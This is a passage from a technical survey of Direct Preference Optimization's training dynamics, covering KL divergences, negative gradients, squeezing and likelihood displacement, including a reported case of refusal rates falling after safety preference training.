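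By Lemma 6.3, weighted supervised learning on fixed data minimises a forward KL. If the responses come from the reference and have weights F(x, y), the loss is −Σ π_ref(y|x) F(x, y) log π_θ(y|x). This is a positive multiple of KL(π̃ || π_θ) plus a constant, where π̃ is the distribution proportional to π_ref F. In reward-weighted regression (RWR), the weight is exp(r/β), so π̃ is the target π*. In Pref-FT, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, π̃ is the distribution of chosen responses, which can be far from the target.

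Lemma 6.2 concerns DPO. Tajwar and colleagues state that contrastive methods such as DPO "do not optimize the reverse KL-divergence". They call these methods mode-seeking, arguing that most of the probability taken from rejected responses goes to whatever was already most likely under the model.

*Cal-DPO* (2024) tries to connect a DPO-like loss to reverse KL directly. It adds a calibration term to DPO's loss and argues that minimising the sum lowers an upper bound on the reverse KL. One step of the proof relies on the reverse KL being no larger than the forward KL, which is false in general and fails at θ = 0 in the three-response example.

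Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found a more secure connection. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l. The policy that minimises DPO's loss is then proportional to π_ref · (π_w/π_l)^(1/β), and the same policy minimises

KL(π || π_w) − KL(π || π_l) + β KL(π || π_ref).

All three divergences average over the policy, as reverse KL does. But the two objectives are only guaranteed to have the same optimal policy when the policy can be any distribution. A model that cannot represent this optimal policy may learn a different policy under each objective.

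### Two meanings of "mode-seeking"

The term usually describes where training ends when the policy cannot match the target, as in the restricted three-response example. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to language models rewarded only for valid answers. As β shrinks, the objective increasingly favours whichever attainable policy produces valid answers most often. A network can easily learn to repeat one valid answer, but it may be unable to produce all valid answers in the right proportions without also producing invalid ones. The paper therefore predicts, qualitatively, that a small β drives the model toward a single answer. This prediction covers reinforcement learning, not DPO.

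The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the usual intuition assumes a policy with one peak, but a pretrained language model has many. In the textbook's illustration, reverse KL moves one of the policy's peaks to the new target and leaves an older peak alone, while forward KL draws probability away from the older peak. So even in this first meaning, a reverse-KL method can preserve more of what the model could already do than a forward-KL method.

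Tajwar and colleagues use "mode-seeking" to describe how fast probability moves during training. The usual argument depends on the model being too restricted to represent the target exactly, but they say theirs holds even when the policy can. In their sense, an objective is mode-seeking if it quickly moves probability to some of the good responses, even if it would eventually cover all of them. The speed matters because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum.

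Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that the route training takes can matter a great deal. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a separate parameter for each response and exact gradients. Even then, the best responses can become exponentially rarer during training. A KL penalty weak enough to permit a high reward pulls the policy back strongly only after this has happened. DPO has a different gradient, so this result may not apply to it.

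### What Lemma 6.2 proves

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π_θ(y_w|x) and log π_θ(y_l|x). The lemma considers updates that change the parameters by η(c₁g_w − c₂g_l), where η is the learning rate and c₁ and c₂ are non-negative weights. DPO uses the same weight for both, and supervised learning sets c₂ to zero. To first order, one step changes the margin log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) by

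η[c₁|g_w|² + c₂|g_l|² − (c₁ + c₂) g_w·g_l].

Subtracting the same expression with c₂ = 0 leaves the contribution of the negative gradient:

ηc₂(|g_l|² − g_w·g_l).

(The paper's appendix mistakenly puts c₁ in front of |g_l|², but this makes no difference for DPO.) The negative gradient therefore widens the margin unless g_w·g_l is larger than |g_l|².

The proof shows that a suitable rejected response always exists by averaging over responses drawn from the policy. The average of g_l is zero, so g_w·g_l also averages zero, while |g_l|² averages more than zero. At least one response must therefore make the bracket positive, but the rejected response in an actual dataset may not. The proof also extends the comparison to later steps by using the same gradients for both runs, even though their parameters differ after the first step.

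The second part of the lemma is about the chosen response. The negative gradient changes log π_θ(y_w|x) by −ηc₂ g_w·g_l, so it does not lower the chosen response's log-probability if g_w·g_l ≤ 0. Tajwar and colleagues call this inequality the gradient alignment condition, and again note that there is always some rejected response that satisfies it.

If each response has its own logit, the inner product g_w·g_l equals Σ π_θ(y)² − π_θ(y_w) − π_θ(y_l). For a uniform policy over n responses this is −1/n, and the condition holds. But if the policy gives probability 0.9 to a third response and 0.05 each to the chosen and rejected ones, the inner product is +0.715, so pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one.

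In language models the two responses also share words and phrasing, which makes it harder to lower the probability of one without lowering the other's. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked DPO on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and found that the gradient term for the chosen response started positive and later turned negative. On a single pair, DPO changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to |g_w|² − g_w·g_l, where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response's log-probability therefore falls only if g_w·g_l is larger than |g_w|², so a positive inner product is not enough.

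*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) weakens the push against tokens in the rejected response whose gradients align with those of the chosen response. As β decreased, ordinary DPO got much worse while GAW-PO kept improving. This suggests that the interference is common enough to affect results.

Even when its conditions hold, the lemma does not establish mode-seeking in either sense. Mode-seeking is about what happens to several good responses, and the lemma only compares one chosen response with one rejected response.

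Nor is a negative gradient peculiar to mode-seeking objectives. Because Σ π_θ ∇log π_θ = 0, a step that reduces the forward KL follows

Σ π*(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = Σ [π*(y|x) − π_θ(y|x)] ∇log π_θ(y|x).

On the right-hand side, the coefficient is negative for every response that the policy produces too often. So the standard mass-covering objective can also have a negative gradient, depending on how one writes it.

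### One step of forward and reverse KL

Tajwar and colleagues make the idea of speed precise by comparing a single step of gradient descent on each divergence (Lemma 6.4). They give each response its own logit, so the policy can match the target. Each logit moves by −η times the derivative given earlier for the unrestricted three-response policy, which is π_θ(y) − π*(y) for forward KL and π_θ(y)[log(π_θ(y)/π*(y)) − KL(π_θ || π*)] for reverse KL.

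Theorem 6.5 uses these formulas to compare pairs of responses. If two responses have the same high target probability but one is currently more likely, reverse KL can favour the likelier one, while forward KL favours the rarer one. If both are far above their shared target, reverse KL lowers the likelier one's probability more, relative to the other's, than forward KL does. If they are equally likely now but have different targets, reverse KL separates their probabilities faster than forward KL does. Each case holds only for suitable constants.

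The constants matter most in the last case. If both responses have probability 0.4 and their targets are 0.3 and 0.1, reverse KL changes the gap between their logits by 0.44η and forward KL changes it by 0.2η. If both have probability 0.01 and their targets are 0.4 and 0.1, reverse KL changes the gap by 0.014η and forward KL by 0.3η, about twenty times as much. Reverse KL multiplies each change by the response's current probability, so it is slow to promote good responses that the policy rarely produces.

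The theorem does not analyse DPO's own loss, but DPO's first step is easy to work out for the same kind of policy. Assume that training starts from the reference and that both responses in each pair are independent draws from it. All implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has weight one half. Averaged over pairs, the logit of y changes by ½ηβ[π_w(y) − π_l(y)]. The two draws together follow the reference, so π_w + π_l = 2π_ref, and the change becomes

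ηβ[π_w(y) − π_ref(y)].

On the first step, Pref-FT changes the logit by η[π_w(y) − π_ref(y)]. This differs from DPO's first step only by the factor β, so the negative gradient does not change the direction of that step in the setting of Theorem 6.5.

The table shows the first step for three responses, with β = 1 and η = 1. Both A and B are good, but B is rare under the reference. Under the rewards that produce this target, labellers prefer A to C 95% of the time and B to C 99% of the time.

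| Response | Reference | Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL | DPO or Pref-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 | +0.44 | +0.14 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.45 | +0.43 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.10 | −0.68 | −0.53 | −0.15 |

DPO and Pref-FT take the same first step, which raises A about seven times as much as B because A appears in the pairs ten times as often. This step looks like reverse KL, and in the speed sense DPO starts out mode-seeking. But Lemma 6.3 classes Pref-FT as mode-covering.

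The methods diverge later in training. Pref-FT converges when the policy matches the chosen responses, with probabilities of 0.336 for A, 0.039 for B and 0.625 for C. DPO continues until it reaches its target, where A and B have 0.45 each. So DPO covers both good responses despite supposedly being mode-seeking, while the supposedly mode-covering Pref-FT rarely produces B.

In general, Pref-FT trained to its optimum on pairs sampled from the reference model can at most double the probability of any response. The probability that a response is the chosen one is 2π_ref(y) times its average chance of winning, which cannot exceed one. DPO has no such limit, since its target multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β).

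### The offline experiments of 2024

Tajwar and colleagues tested whether the negative gradient helps when training uses a fixed dataset. They expected it to help most when the reference model rarely produces good responses.

Their simplest task was a bandit problem, in which the model gives one response and receives a reward. A transformer with 0.9 million parameters wrote ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, numbered 0 to 99. The reference policy was centred near token 15. The best token was 70 under reward R1 and 20 under reward R2. Each token's reward was exp(−(distance/10)²), where distance is measured from the best token, and a response's reward was the average over its tokens. Under the reference policy, token 70 was about eight times rarer than token 20, so a response of ten 70s was about a billion times rarer than one of ten 20s.

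For each prompt, they drew ten responses from the reference. They trained with RWR, with best-of-N (supervised learning on the best of the ten), and with IPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. IPO pushes the log-ratio margin of each pair toward a fixed value, which was 10 in these runs. They also trained with a version of best-of-N that adds a term to lower the probability of the other nine responses, down to a threshold.

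IPO learned a better policy than best-of-N or RWR. On R1, its average reward was 0.82 out of 1. On R2, where good responses were common, its lead over RWR was smaller, and in a simpler version with one-token responses, best-of-N beat it. Adding the negative term to best-of-N improved it considerably on both rewards, and it then matched IPO.

The best-of-N comparison is the cleanest test of the negative gradient, because the data were the same with and without it. But adding the negative gradient also changes the optimum. Supervised learning on the best of ten samples can make a response at most ten times as likely as under the reference, and the negative gradient removes this limit. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the negative gradient matters because it moves the policy faster or because it allows the policy to move further.

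The next three tasks used language models and rewards based on the length of the response.

| Task | Preferred responses | Offline result |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Shorter ones, which are rare under the reference | DPO well ahead of Pref-FT and RWR |
| Mode Length | Those close to the average length of 203 | All methods similar |
| Skew Length | Shorter ones, with 95% of the data cut to short random lengths | DPO ahead of Pref-FT and RWR |

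DPO reached an average length of 1.0 on Min Length and 11.8 on Skew Length, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

Pref-FT can produce near-empty responses at most twice as often as the reference does, however long it trains, and this limit explains much of why it does worse on Min Length. RWR does not have this limit in principle, since its target can be as concentrated as DPO's. But the negative gradient still gives DPO an advantage on a fixed dataset, where RWR can only copy the best responses in the data and DPO can learn to write something shorter than any of them.

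The last comparisons used ordinary preference data. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback, Pythia-1.4B generated two responses to each prompt and a reward model ranked them. On UltraFeedback, the model was Mistral-7B and the responses came from stronger models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. DPO raised the average reward more than Pref-FT did on both.

The margin between chosen and rejected responses also grew much more under DPO. Pref-FT raised the likelihood of both responses, even though it trained only on the chosen ones. This agrees with the first part of Lemma 6.2. The results agree less well with the second part, because on AlpacaFarm DPO lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses while Pref-FT raised it.

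These experiments support the claim about speed, though they also show that DPO moves probability further, not just faster. They do not show that DPO is mode-seeking in the usual sense. In the bandit and length tasks, the reward has a single peak, so there is no second group of good responses that the policy could miss. The AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback comparisons measured average reward and likelihoods, which do not show how many kinds of good answer the model still gives.

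Theorem 6.5 doesn't explain the results well either. DPO's advantage was largest where good responses were rare, which is where minimizing reverse KL changes the policy slowly.

### Later measurements of the negative gradient

Later work supports the idea that models can learn quickly from bad examples. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found a phase of training in which each additional negative example improved accuracy about ten times as much as an additional positive one. But for DPO, it may not matter much which rejected responses are used. When Pan and colleagues held the chosen responses fixed, varying the quality of the rejected ones made little difference, while improving the chosen responses helped consistently.

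Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured the two halves of DPO's gradient separately. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and recorded the final model's responses to new prompts, taking the most likely token at each step. For the checkpoints saved during training, they then calculated whether each half of the gradient was moving the model toward or away from those responses. Since the responses are close to the peaks of the final policy, this is nearly a direct test of whether the negative gradient creates those peaks.

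For new prompts from UltraFeedback, the positive half of the gradient accounted for most of the model's movement toward its final responses, and the negative half had no clear effect. For prompts from a different dataset, the negative half at first pushed the model away from its final responses, and only later toward them. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar switch. Removing the negative half early in training lowered the win rate, so it was useful at that stage, apparently because it slowed the movement toward the final responses.

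This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the negative gradient makes the policy concentrate on a few responses early on. It fits better with a late effect on unfamiliar prompts. But the method covers only one final response per prompt, so it could miss a shift toward other likely responses.

In reinforcement learning, a negative gradient can even keep a policy spread out. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that entropy stayed high when models were trained only by penalizing their own incorrect answers, but fell when they were trained only by rewarding correct ones. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B in open-ended question answering. The wrong answers a model samples usually have fairly high probability under that model, and lowering it frees probability for the alternatives. DPO's fixed datasets, by contrast, often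 contain rejected responses from other models, which the model in training may already have been unlikely to write.

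## Where the probability taken from rejected responses goes

Probabilities sum to one, so when a rejected response loses probability, other responses gain it. The argument around Lemma 6.2 assumed that most of it goes to responses that were already likely under the model, which would make DPO mode-seeking. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a mechanism that would shift probability this way, which they call the squeezing effect.

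### One update on four responses

Suppose a policy gives four responses, A to D, probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and each response has its own logit. We lower D's probability by taking a step of size 1 against the gradient of log π(D). That gradient is 1 − π(D) for D's logit and −π(y) for the logit of any other response y. The step therefore lowers D's logit by 0.95 and raises each other logit by that response's own probability: 0.60 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.10 for C. The most likely response's logit therefore rises the most.

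Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, then divided by the sum of these products. The products are 1.093, 0.321, 0.111 and 0.019, which sum to 1.544.

| Response | Start | Push D down | Push A down | Raise B and push D down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.708 | 0.454 | 0.429 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.208 | 0.362 | 0.486 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.125 | 0.072 |
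| D | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.013 |
| Entropy | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.15 | 0.96 |

Lowering D's probability raises only A's. D loses less than 0.04, but A gains 0.108, and about two thirds of that gain comes from B and C, which nobody rejected.

The inner-product formula in the previous section implies that a small downward push on D changes the log-probability of any other response y in proportion to π(y) + π(D) − Σπ². So y gains probability only if π(y) is above Σπ² − π(D), which is 0.385 here. Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected response always loses probability and that the most likely of the other responses always gains it. The formula also reproduces two trends they describe. A more concentrated policy has a larger Σπ², which raises the threshold, so fewer responses gain. A less likely rejected response also raises the threshold.

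The third column shows the opposite case, in which the rejected response is the mode. The bar is negative, every other response gains probability, and entropy rises. This is consistent with the reinforcement-learning results in the previous section, where models penalised for their own wrong answers stayed diverse.

Little in DPO prevents it from pushing down responses that are already very unlikely. The push on D's logit is 1 − π(D), which approaches its maximum as π(D) approaches zero. Only the weighting factor σ(…) shrinks during training, and it starts at one half however unlikely the rejected response is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to such "easy negatives", whose gradient stays large even when the loss is small.

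But DPO pushes the chosen response up in the same step that it pushes the rejected one down. If B is the chosen response, the step also adds 0.75 to B's logit and subtracts 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05 from those of A, C and D. For A and C, this cancels the boosts from pushing D down, so the net changes are +1 for B and −1 for D. The unnormalised values for A, B, C and D are then 0.600, 0.680, 0.100 and 0.018, which sum to 1.398. As the last column shows, A's probability falls and B becomes the most likely response. A and C keep their ratio of six to one, so A gains no advantage over C from having been the mode.

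With independent logits, a small update on a preference pair always raises the probability of the chosen response, since its log-probability grows at the rate 1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l). The probabilities of all responses outside the pair fall if the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one, and rise if it is less likely. Squeezing requires something that separates the upward push on the chosen response from the downward push on the rejected one.

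### Why the cancellation fails in language models

A language model assigns logits to the next token given a context (the prompt and the tokens written so far), not to whole responses. Suppose the chosen answer is "Paris is the capital" and the rejected one is "It must be Lyon". The first token of each is predicted from the prompt alone, so the two pushes act on the same softmax and cancel as above. From the second token on, the contexts differ. After "It", the only push is downward, on "must", and after "Paris", the only push is upward, on "is".

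If each context had its own parameters, the downward pushes would concentrate the next-token distribution only partway through rejected responses, which the model is learning not to start. In a real network, the same weights compute the logits in every context, so the effect spreads to contexts that the network represents similarly. Ren and Sutherland conclude that the upward and downward pushes cancel when the contexts are identical and that squeezing dominates when they are dissimilar. They leave the cases in between to future work.

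To test this on real models, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated or scrambled sentences. Under DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely. Paraphrases of chosen responses fell more slowly than paraphrases of rejected ones, so the model was learning the preference.

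Meanwhile, the most likely next tokens gained probability. Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probabilities of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen response, and the total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. For a 100-token response, this means the top token's typical probability rose from 0.32 to 0.53. Models that had more supervised fine-tuning before DPO, and so started with sharper distributions, lost probability on the tracked responses faster, as the theory predicts.

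This is good evidence that next-token distributions sharpen, but it doesn't show where the probability of whole responses went. After supervised fine-tuning, the chosen responses had an average log-probability of about −90, or a probability below 10⁻³⁹. Even if such a response lost all of its probability, that would add almost nothing to another response. The top tokens were also measured along the text of the chosen response, which the model was becoming less likely to write. Sampling from the trained model would show directly whether its responses had become less varied.

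To reduce this concentration, Ren and Sutherland run supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are less unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. On Qwen1.5-1.8B, the top tokens then gained less probability. The model won 47% of comparisons with the standard one before DPO, but after four epochs of DPO it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Concentrating probability on the top tokens therefore seems to have hurt quality, at least in this setup.

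### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study a related failure that they call likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls but the chosen responses become less likely on average. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Small steps on independent logits cannot cause this, so shared parameters must be responsible. In a simple example, the answer to a prompt is one token, "Yes", "No" or "Never", and the model's hidden state is a single number. Each token's logit is the hidden state times a coefficient for that token, plus a constant. The coefficients are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", which treats "Never" as a stronger "No". Only the hidden state can change.

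Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. A move of one unit changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +1, −1 and −2. If their probabilities started at 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, they are now 0.29, 0.70 and 0.01. The loss has improved because "No" became more likely relative to "Never", but both lost probability to "Yes". After another move of one unit, the probability of "Yes" is 0.75.

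In real models, hidden states and coefficients are vectors, and training changes both. Razin and colleagues analyse gradient descent with a very small step, treating the hidden states as free parameters. For one-token answers, they show that a third token gains in proportion to the inner product of its vector with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors, up to a shift common to all third tokens. If the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, the difference between their vectors may contain little of what they have in common, and the vector of a token with the opposite meaning can align with that difference.

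They saw this in actual models. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
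| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "No", and several forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", and "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

In each of these runs, the chosen token was the mode when DPO began, and DPO moved probability from it to tokens that had been rare, which is the reverse of squeezing. That makes sense because a pair of one-token answers has only one context, in which the two pushes cancel. The experiment rules out several earlier explanations, such as too many training examples or too many tokens per response. Base models without the supervised stage behaved similarly.

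For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states at all positions in the chosen response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|².

The CHES score has the same form as the condition in the previous section, by which a pair lowers the probability of its own chosen response if g_w·g_l is larger than |g_w|², but it uses summed hidden states in place of gradients. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs sorted by CHES, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, for every model tested, and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

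The most serious example comes from safety training. The researchers had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, and labeled refusals as preferred over compliance. These models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised refusals less than the filtering did.

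The models generated the responses in these pairs themselves, so the rejected responses were not especially unlikely. On-policy pairs may reduce squeezing, but they don't prevent displacement if the preferred and rejected responses are too similar.

### When chosen responses gain and when they lose

A fall in the chosen response's likelihood can be correct. The target policy satisfies log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z, so it lowers the likelihood of every response whose reward is below β log Z. If both responses in a pair fall below that threshold, the target makes both less likely, including the chosen one.

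Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO also makes their probability more likely to fall during DPO. If the reference model matched the distribution of chosen responses exactly, the average change in their log-probability would be E_{y∼π_ref}[log(π_θ/π_ref)] = −KL(π_ref || π_θ), which is never positive. Tajwar and colleagues credit this observation to Rafailov and others in 2024, and note that the match is not exact in ordinary training.

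Tajwar and colleagues found that the probability of chosen responses rose in some experiments and fell in others. In the bandit task, with few prompts, IPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. With more prompts, both fell, and the probability went to responses outside the dataset. DPO lowered the likelihood of chosen responses on AlpacaFarm but raised it on UltraFeedback. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that this is because Mistral-7B, the UltraFeedback model, had more capacity than Pythia-1.4B, and because UltraFeedback's pairs were easier to tell apart. They changed the model and the dataset together, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

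Mouiche and Bahi (2026) provide a better comparison in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, where they trained four models on the same two datasets. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, the average log-probability of the chosen response changed by −11.90 for Pythia-410M, −6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B and −0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it changed by −7.33 for Pythia-410M and +1.13 for LLaMA-7B. The change therefore depends on both the model and the data. Size alone does not explain the differences between models, because the two 7B models had very different results on HH.

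Once a chosen response starts to lose probability under DPO, it usually keeps losing it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual responses over four epochs of DPO. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, a variant that pulls a chosen response back towards the reference more strongly as its probability falls, the figure was 4.21%.

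### Gating the rejected gradient

If the damage comes from pushing on responses that are already unlikely, weakening only those pushes should help. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate,

g = σ(50(s − 0.10)),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The gate is about 0.99 when s is 0.2, one half when s is 0.1, and 0.007 when s is close to zero. Training treats g as a constant, so the model cannot lower its loss by manipulating the gate. A second version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities instead of the mean.

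The table shows how log-probabilities for Pythia-410M on HH changed relative to the model before preference training. "Margin" is the change in the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after supervised training on both responses | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
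| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Under plain DPO, the most likely tokens gained 5.85 while everything else fell, the same pattern Ren and Sutherland found. Their remedy did not stop the chosen responses from falling here. Gated DPO and IPO reached the same margin, but unrelated responses fell much less under gated DPO, so the gate's benefit does not come only from limiting the margin. Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate, by pulling the implicit rewards towards fixed values.

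But the gate also makes the margin inside the loss grow more slowly, which keeps the weighting factor higher and lets the upward push on the chosen response last longer. The gain in chosen likelihood therefore does not measure squeezing alone.

With the gate, chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The gated models won all 32 comparisons judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi say that gating preserves entropy in a small softmax simulation. For language models they report likelihoods rather than entropy, so we don't know how much more varied the gated models' responses were.

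### Using curvature to limit squeezing

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe squeezing in terms of curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the logits change. They subtract the one-hot vector for the rejected response from the vector of predicted probabilities, then split the result into components along the eigenvectors of the loss's second-derivative matrix. To first order, a step of effective size η that lowers the rejected response's probability multiplies the component in a direction with curvature λ by 1 + ηλ, so components in the directions of highest curvature grow fastest.

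Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the parameters a short distance to where the loss is higher and uses the gradient from that point. With the appropriate sign, it changes the factor to 1 + η(λ − ρλ²), where ρ depends on the distance moved. The correction is largest where the curvature is highest, so SAM slows the growth of the top response and the decline of the rejected one. The analysis covers a single softmax with fixed features, and it considers raising or lowering a response's probability separately, so it leaves out the cancellation between the chosen and rejected updates in a pair.

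Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the computation needed for training. Luo and colleagues move only the output layer's weights, which adds 2–3% to the training time. For GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the likelihood of chosen responses, slowed the fall in the likelihood of rejected ones, and stopped the most confident responses from gaining likelihood. Pythia's win rate against the chosen responses rose from 56.4% to 60.5% on HH and from 34.8% to 36.6% on TL;DR.

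They also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. After one epoch of plain DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell only from 80.5% to 77.0%, far less than in Razin and colleagues' run, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the training settings. With the output-layer method, the refusal rate was 81.4%. The reported rates match whole numbers out of 370 prompts, so that improvement over the original model is three prompts. Combining the method with CHES filtering gave a much clearer gain, to 93.2%.

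### Three destinations

The chosen response tends to gain probability when the network represents it differently enough from the rejected one. A low CHES score is the best available sign of this difference. Similarity between the two representations explains why pairs of near-identical refusals did so much harm. Dataset size also matters, because training on other pairs changes the same parameters.

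The most likely token gains probability when training in a given context mostly pushes down tokens that are already unlikely. This is more likely to happen when responses are long and diverge early, when the rejected text comes from other models, and when extensive fine-tuning has already made the policy sharp. In these cases, DPO concentrates probability on what is already most likely under the policy, whereas reverse KL would concentrate it on responses that have high probability under the target. Squeezing can therefore strengthen a token that leads to a bad answer or to repetition.

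Responses outside the data gain probability when the difference between the chosen and rejected responses points towards them, as "No" minus "Never" pointed towards "Yes". This can take probability from both the current mode and the target's good responses, so neither "mode-seeking" nor "mass-covering" describes it.

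## How the number of responses per prompt links the two accounts

The forward-KL account of DPO relies on a limit of infinitely many responses per prompt, and the mode-seeking account relies on pushing down the probability of a single rejected response. Both the limit and this downward push follow from the gradient of the K-response loss that Ji and colleagues introduced.

### The gradient for K responses

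Write s_i = β_π log(π_θ(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)) for the score of response i. The loss compares the reward's share of each response, p_r(i), with the model's share, p_θ(i), which is the softmax of the scores. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the derivative of this loss with respect to s_i is p_θ(i) − p_r(i). The reference is constant, so

∇L = −β_π Σ_i [p_r(i) − p_θ(i)] ∇log π_θ(y_i|x).

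Training therefore raises a response's log-probability when its reward share is larger than its model share, and lowers it when its reward share is smaller.

With two responses and a hard label, the bracket is σ(−u) for the chosen response and −σ(−u) for the rejected one, where u is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Substituting these values gives the DPO gradient, including its negative term.

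*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives that, with K responses per prompt and one winner, the winner's weight is 1 minus its model share and each loser's weight is the negative of its own share. At the start of training with K = 8, the winner gets +7/8 and each of the seven losers gets −1/8. As K grows, the negative gradient remains but spreads over more responses. *ReNCE* (2026) trains reasoning models with a loss of this kind, using DPO's implicit reward as the score.

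### The negative half in the limit

In the limit of many responses drawn from the reference, the positive half of the gradient, Σ_i p_r(i) ∇log π_θ(y_i|x), becomes an average over the tempered target π̂*. The negative half becomes an average over the tempered policy:

Σ_i p_θ(i) ∇log π_θ(y_i|x) → Σ_y π̂_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x).

To see what this average is, let N_θ = Σ_y π_θ(y|x)^β π_ref(y|x)^(1−β) be the normaliser of the tempered policy, with DPO's setting β_π = β. Differentiating its logarithm gives

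∇log N_θ = β Σ_y π̂_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x).

The push against rejected responses therefore estimates the gradient of the log-normaliser in the forward KL between tempered distributions. If β = 1, the tempered policy is the policy itself, so N_θ is always 1 and the average is zero. For other values of β, the average is zero at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, but generally not afterwards.

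If every response has its own logit, for example, a step of size η changes the logit of y by ηβ[π̂*(y) − π_θ(y)] from the positive half and ηβ[π_θ(y) − π̂_θ(y)] from the negative half. With the positive half alone, training would stop at the tempered target, which has probabilities of 0.374, 0.374 and 0.253 in the first three-response example with β = 0.1. With both halves, training continues to 0.495, 0.495 and 0.010.

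Tajwar and colleagues were therefore right that the negative gradient makes the policy more concentrated. But here the policy becomes more concentrated because the bad response loses probability, while the two good ones stay equally likely, and the objective is a forward KL throughout.

### How many responses are enough

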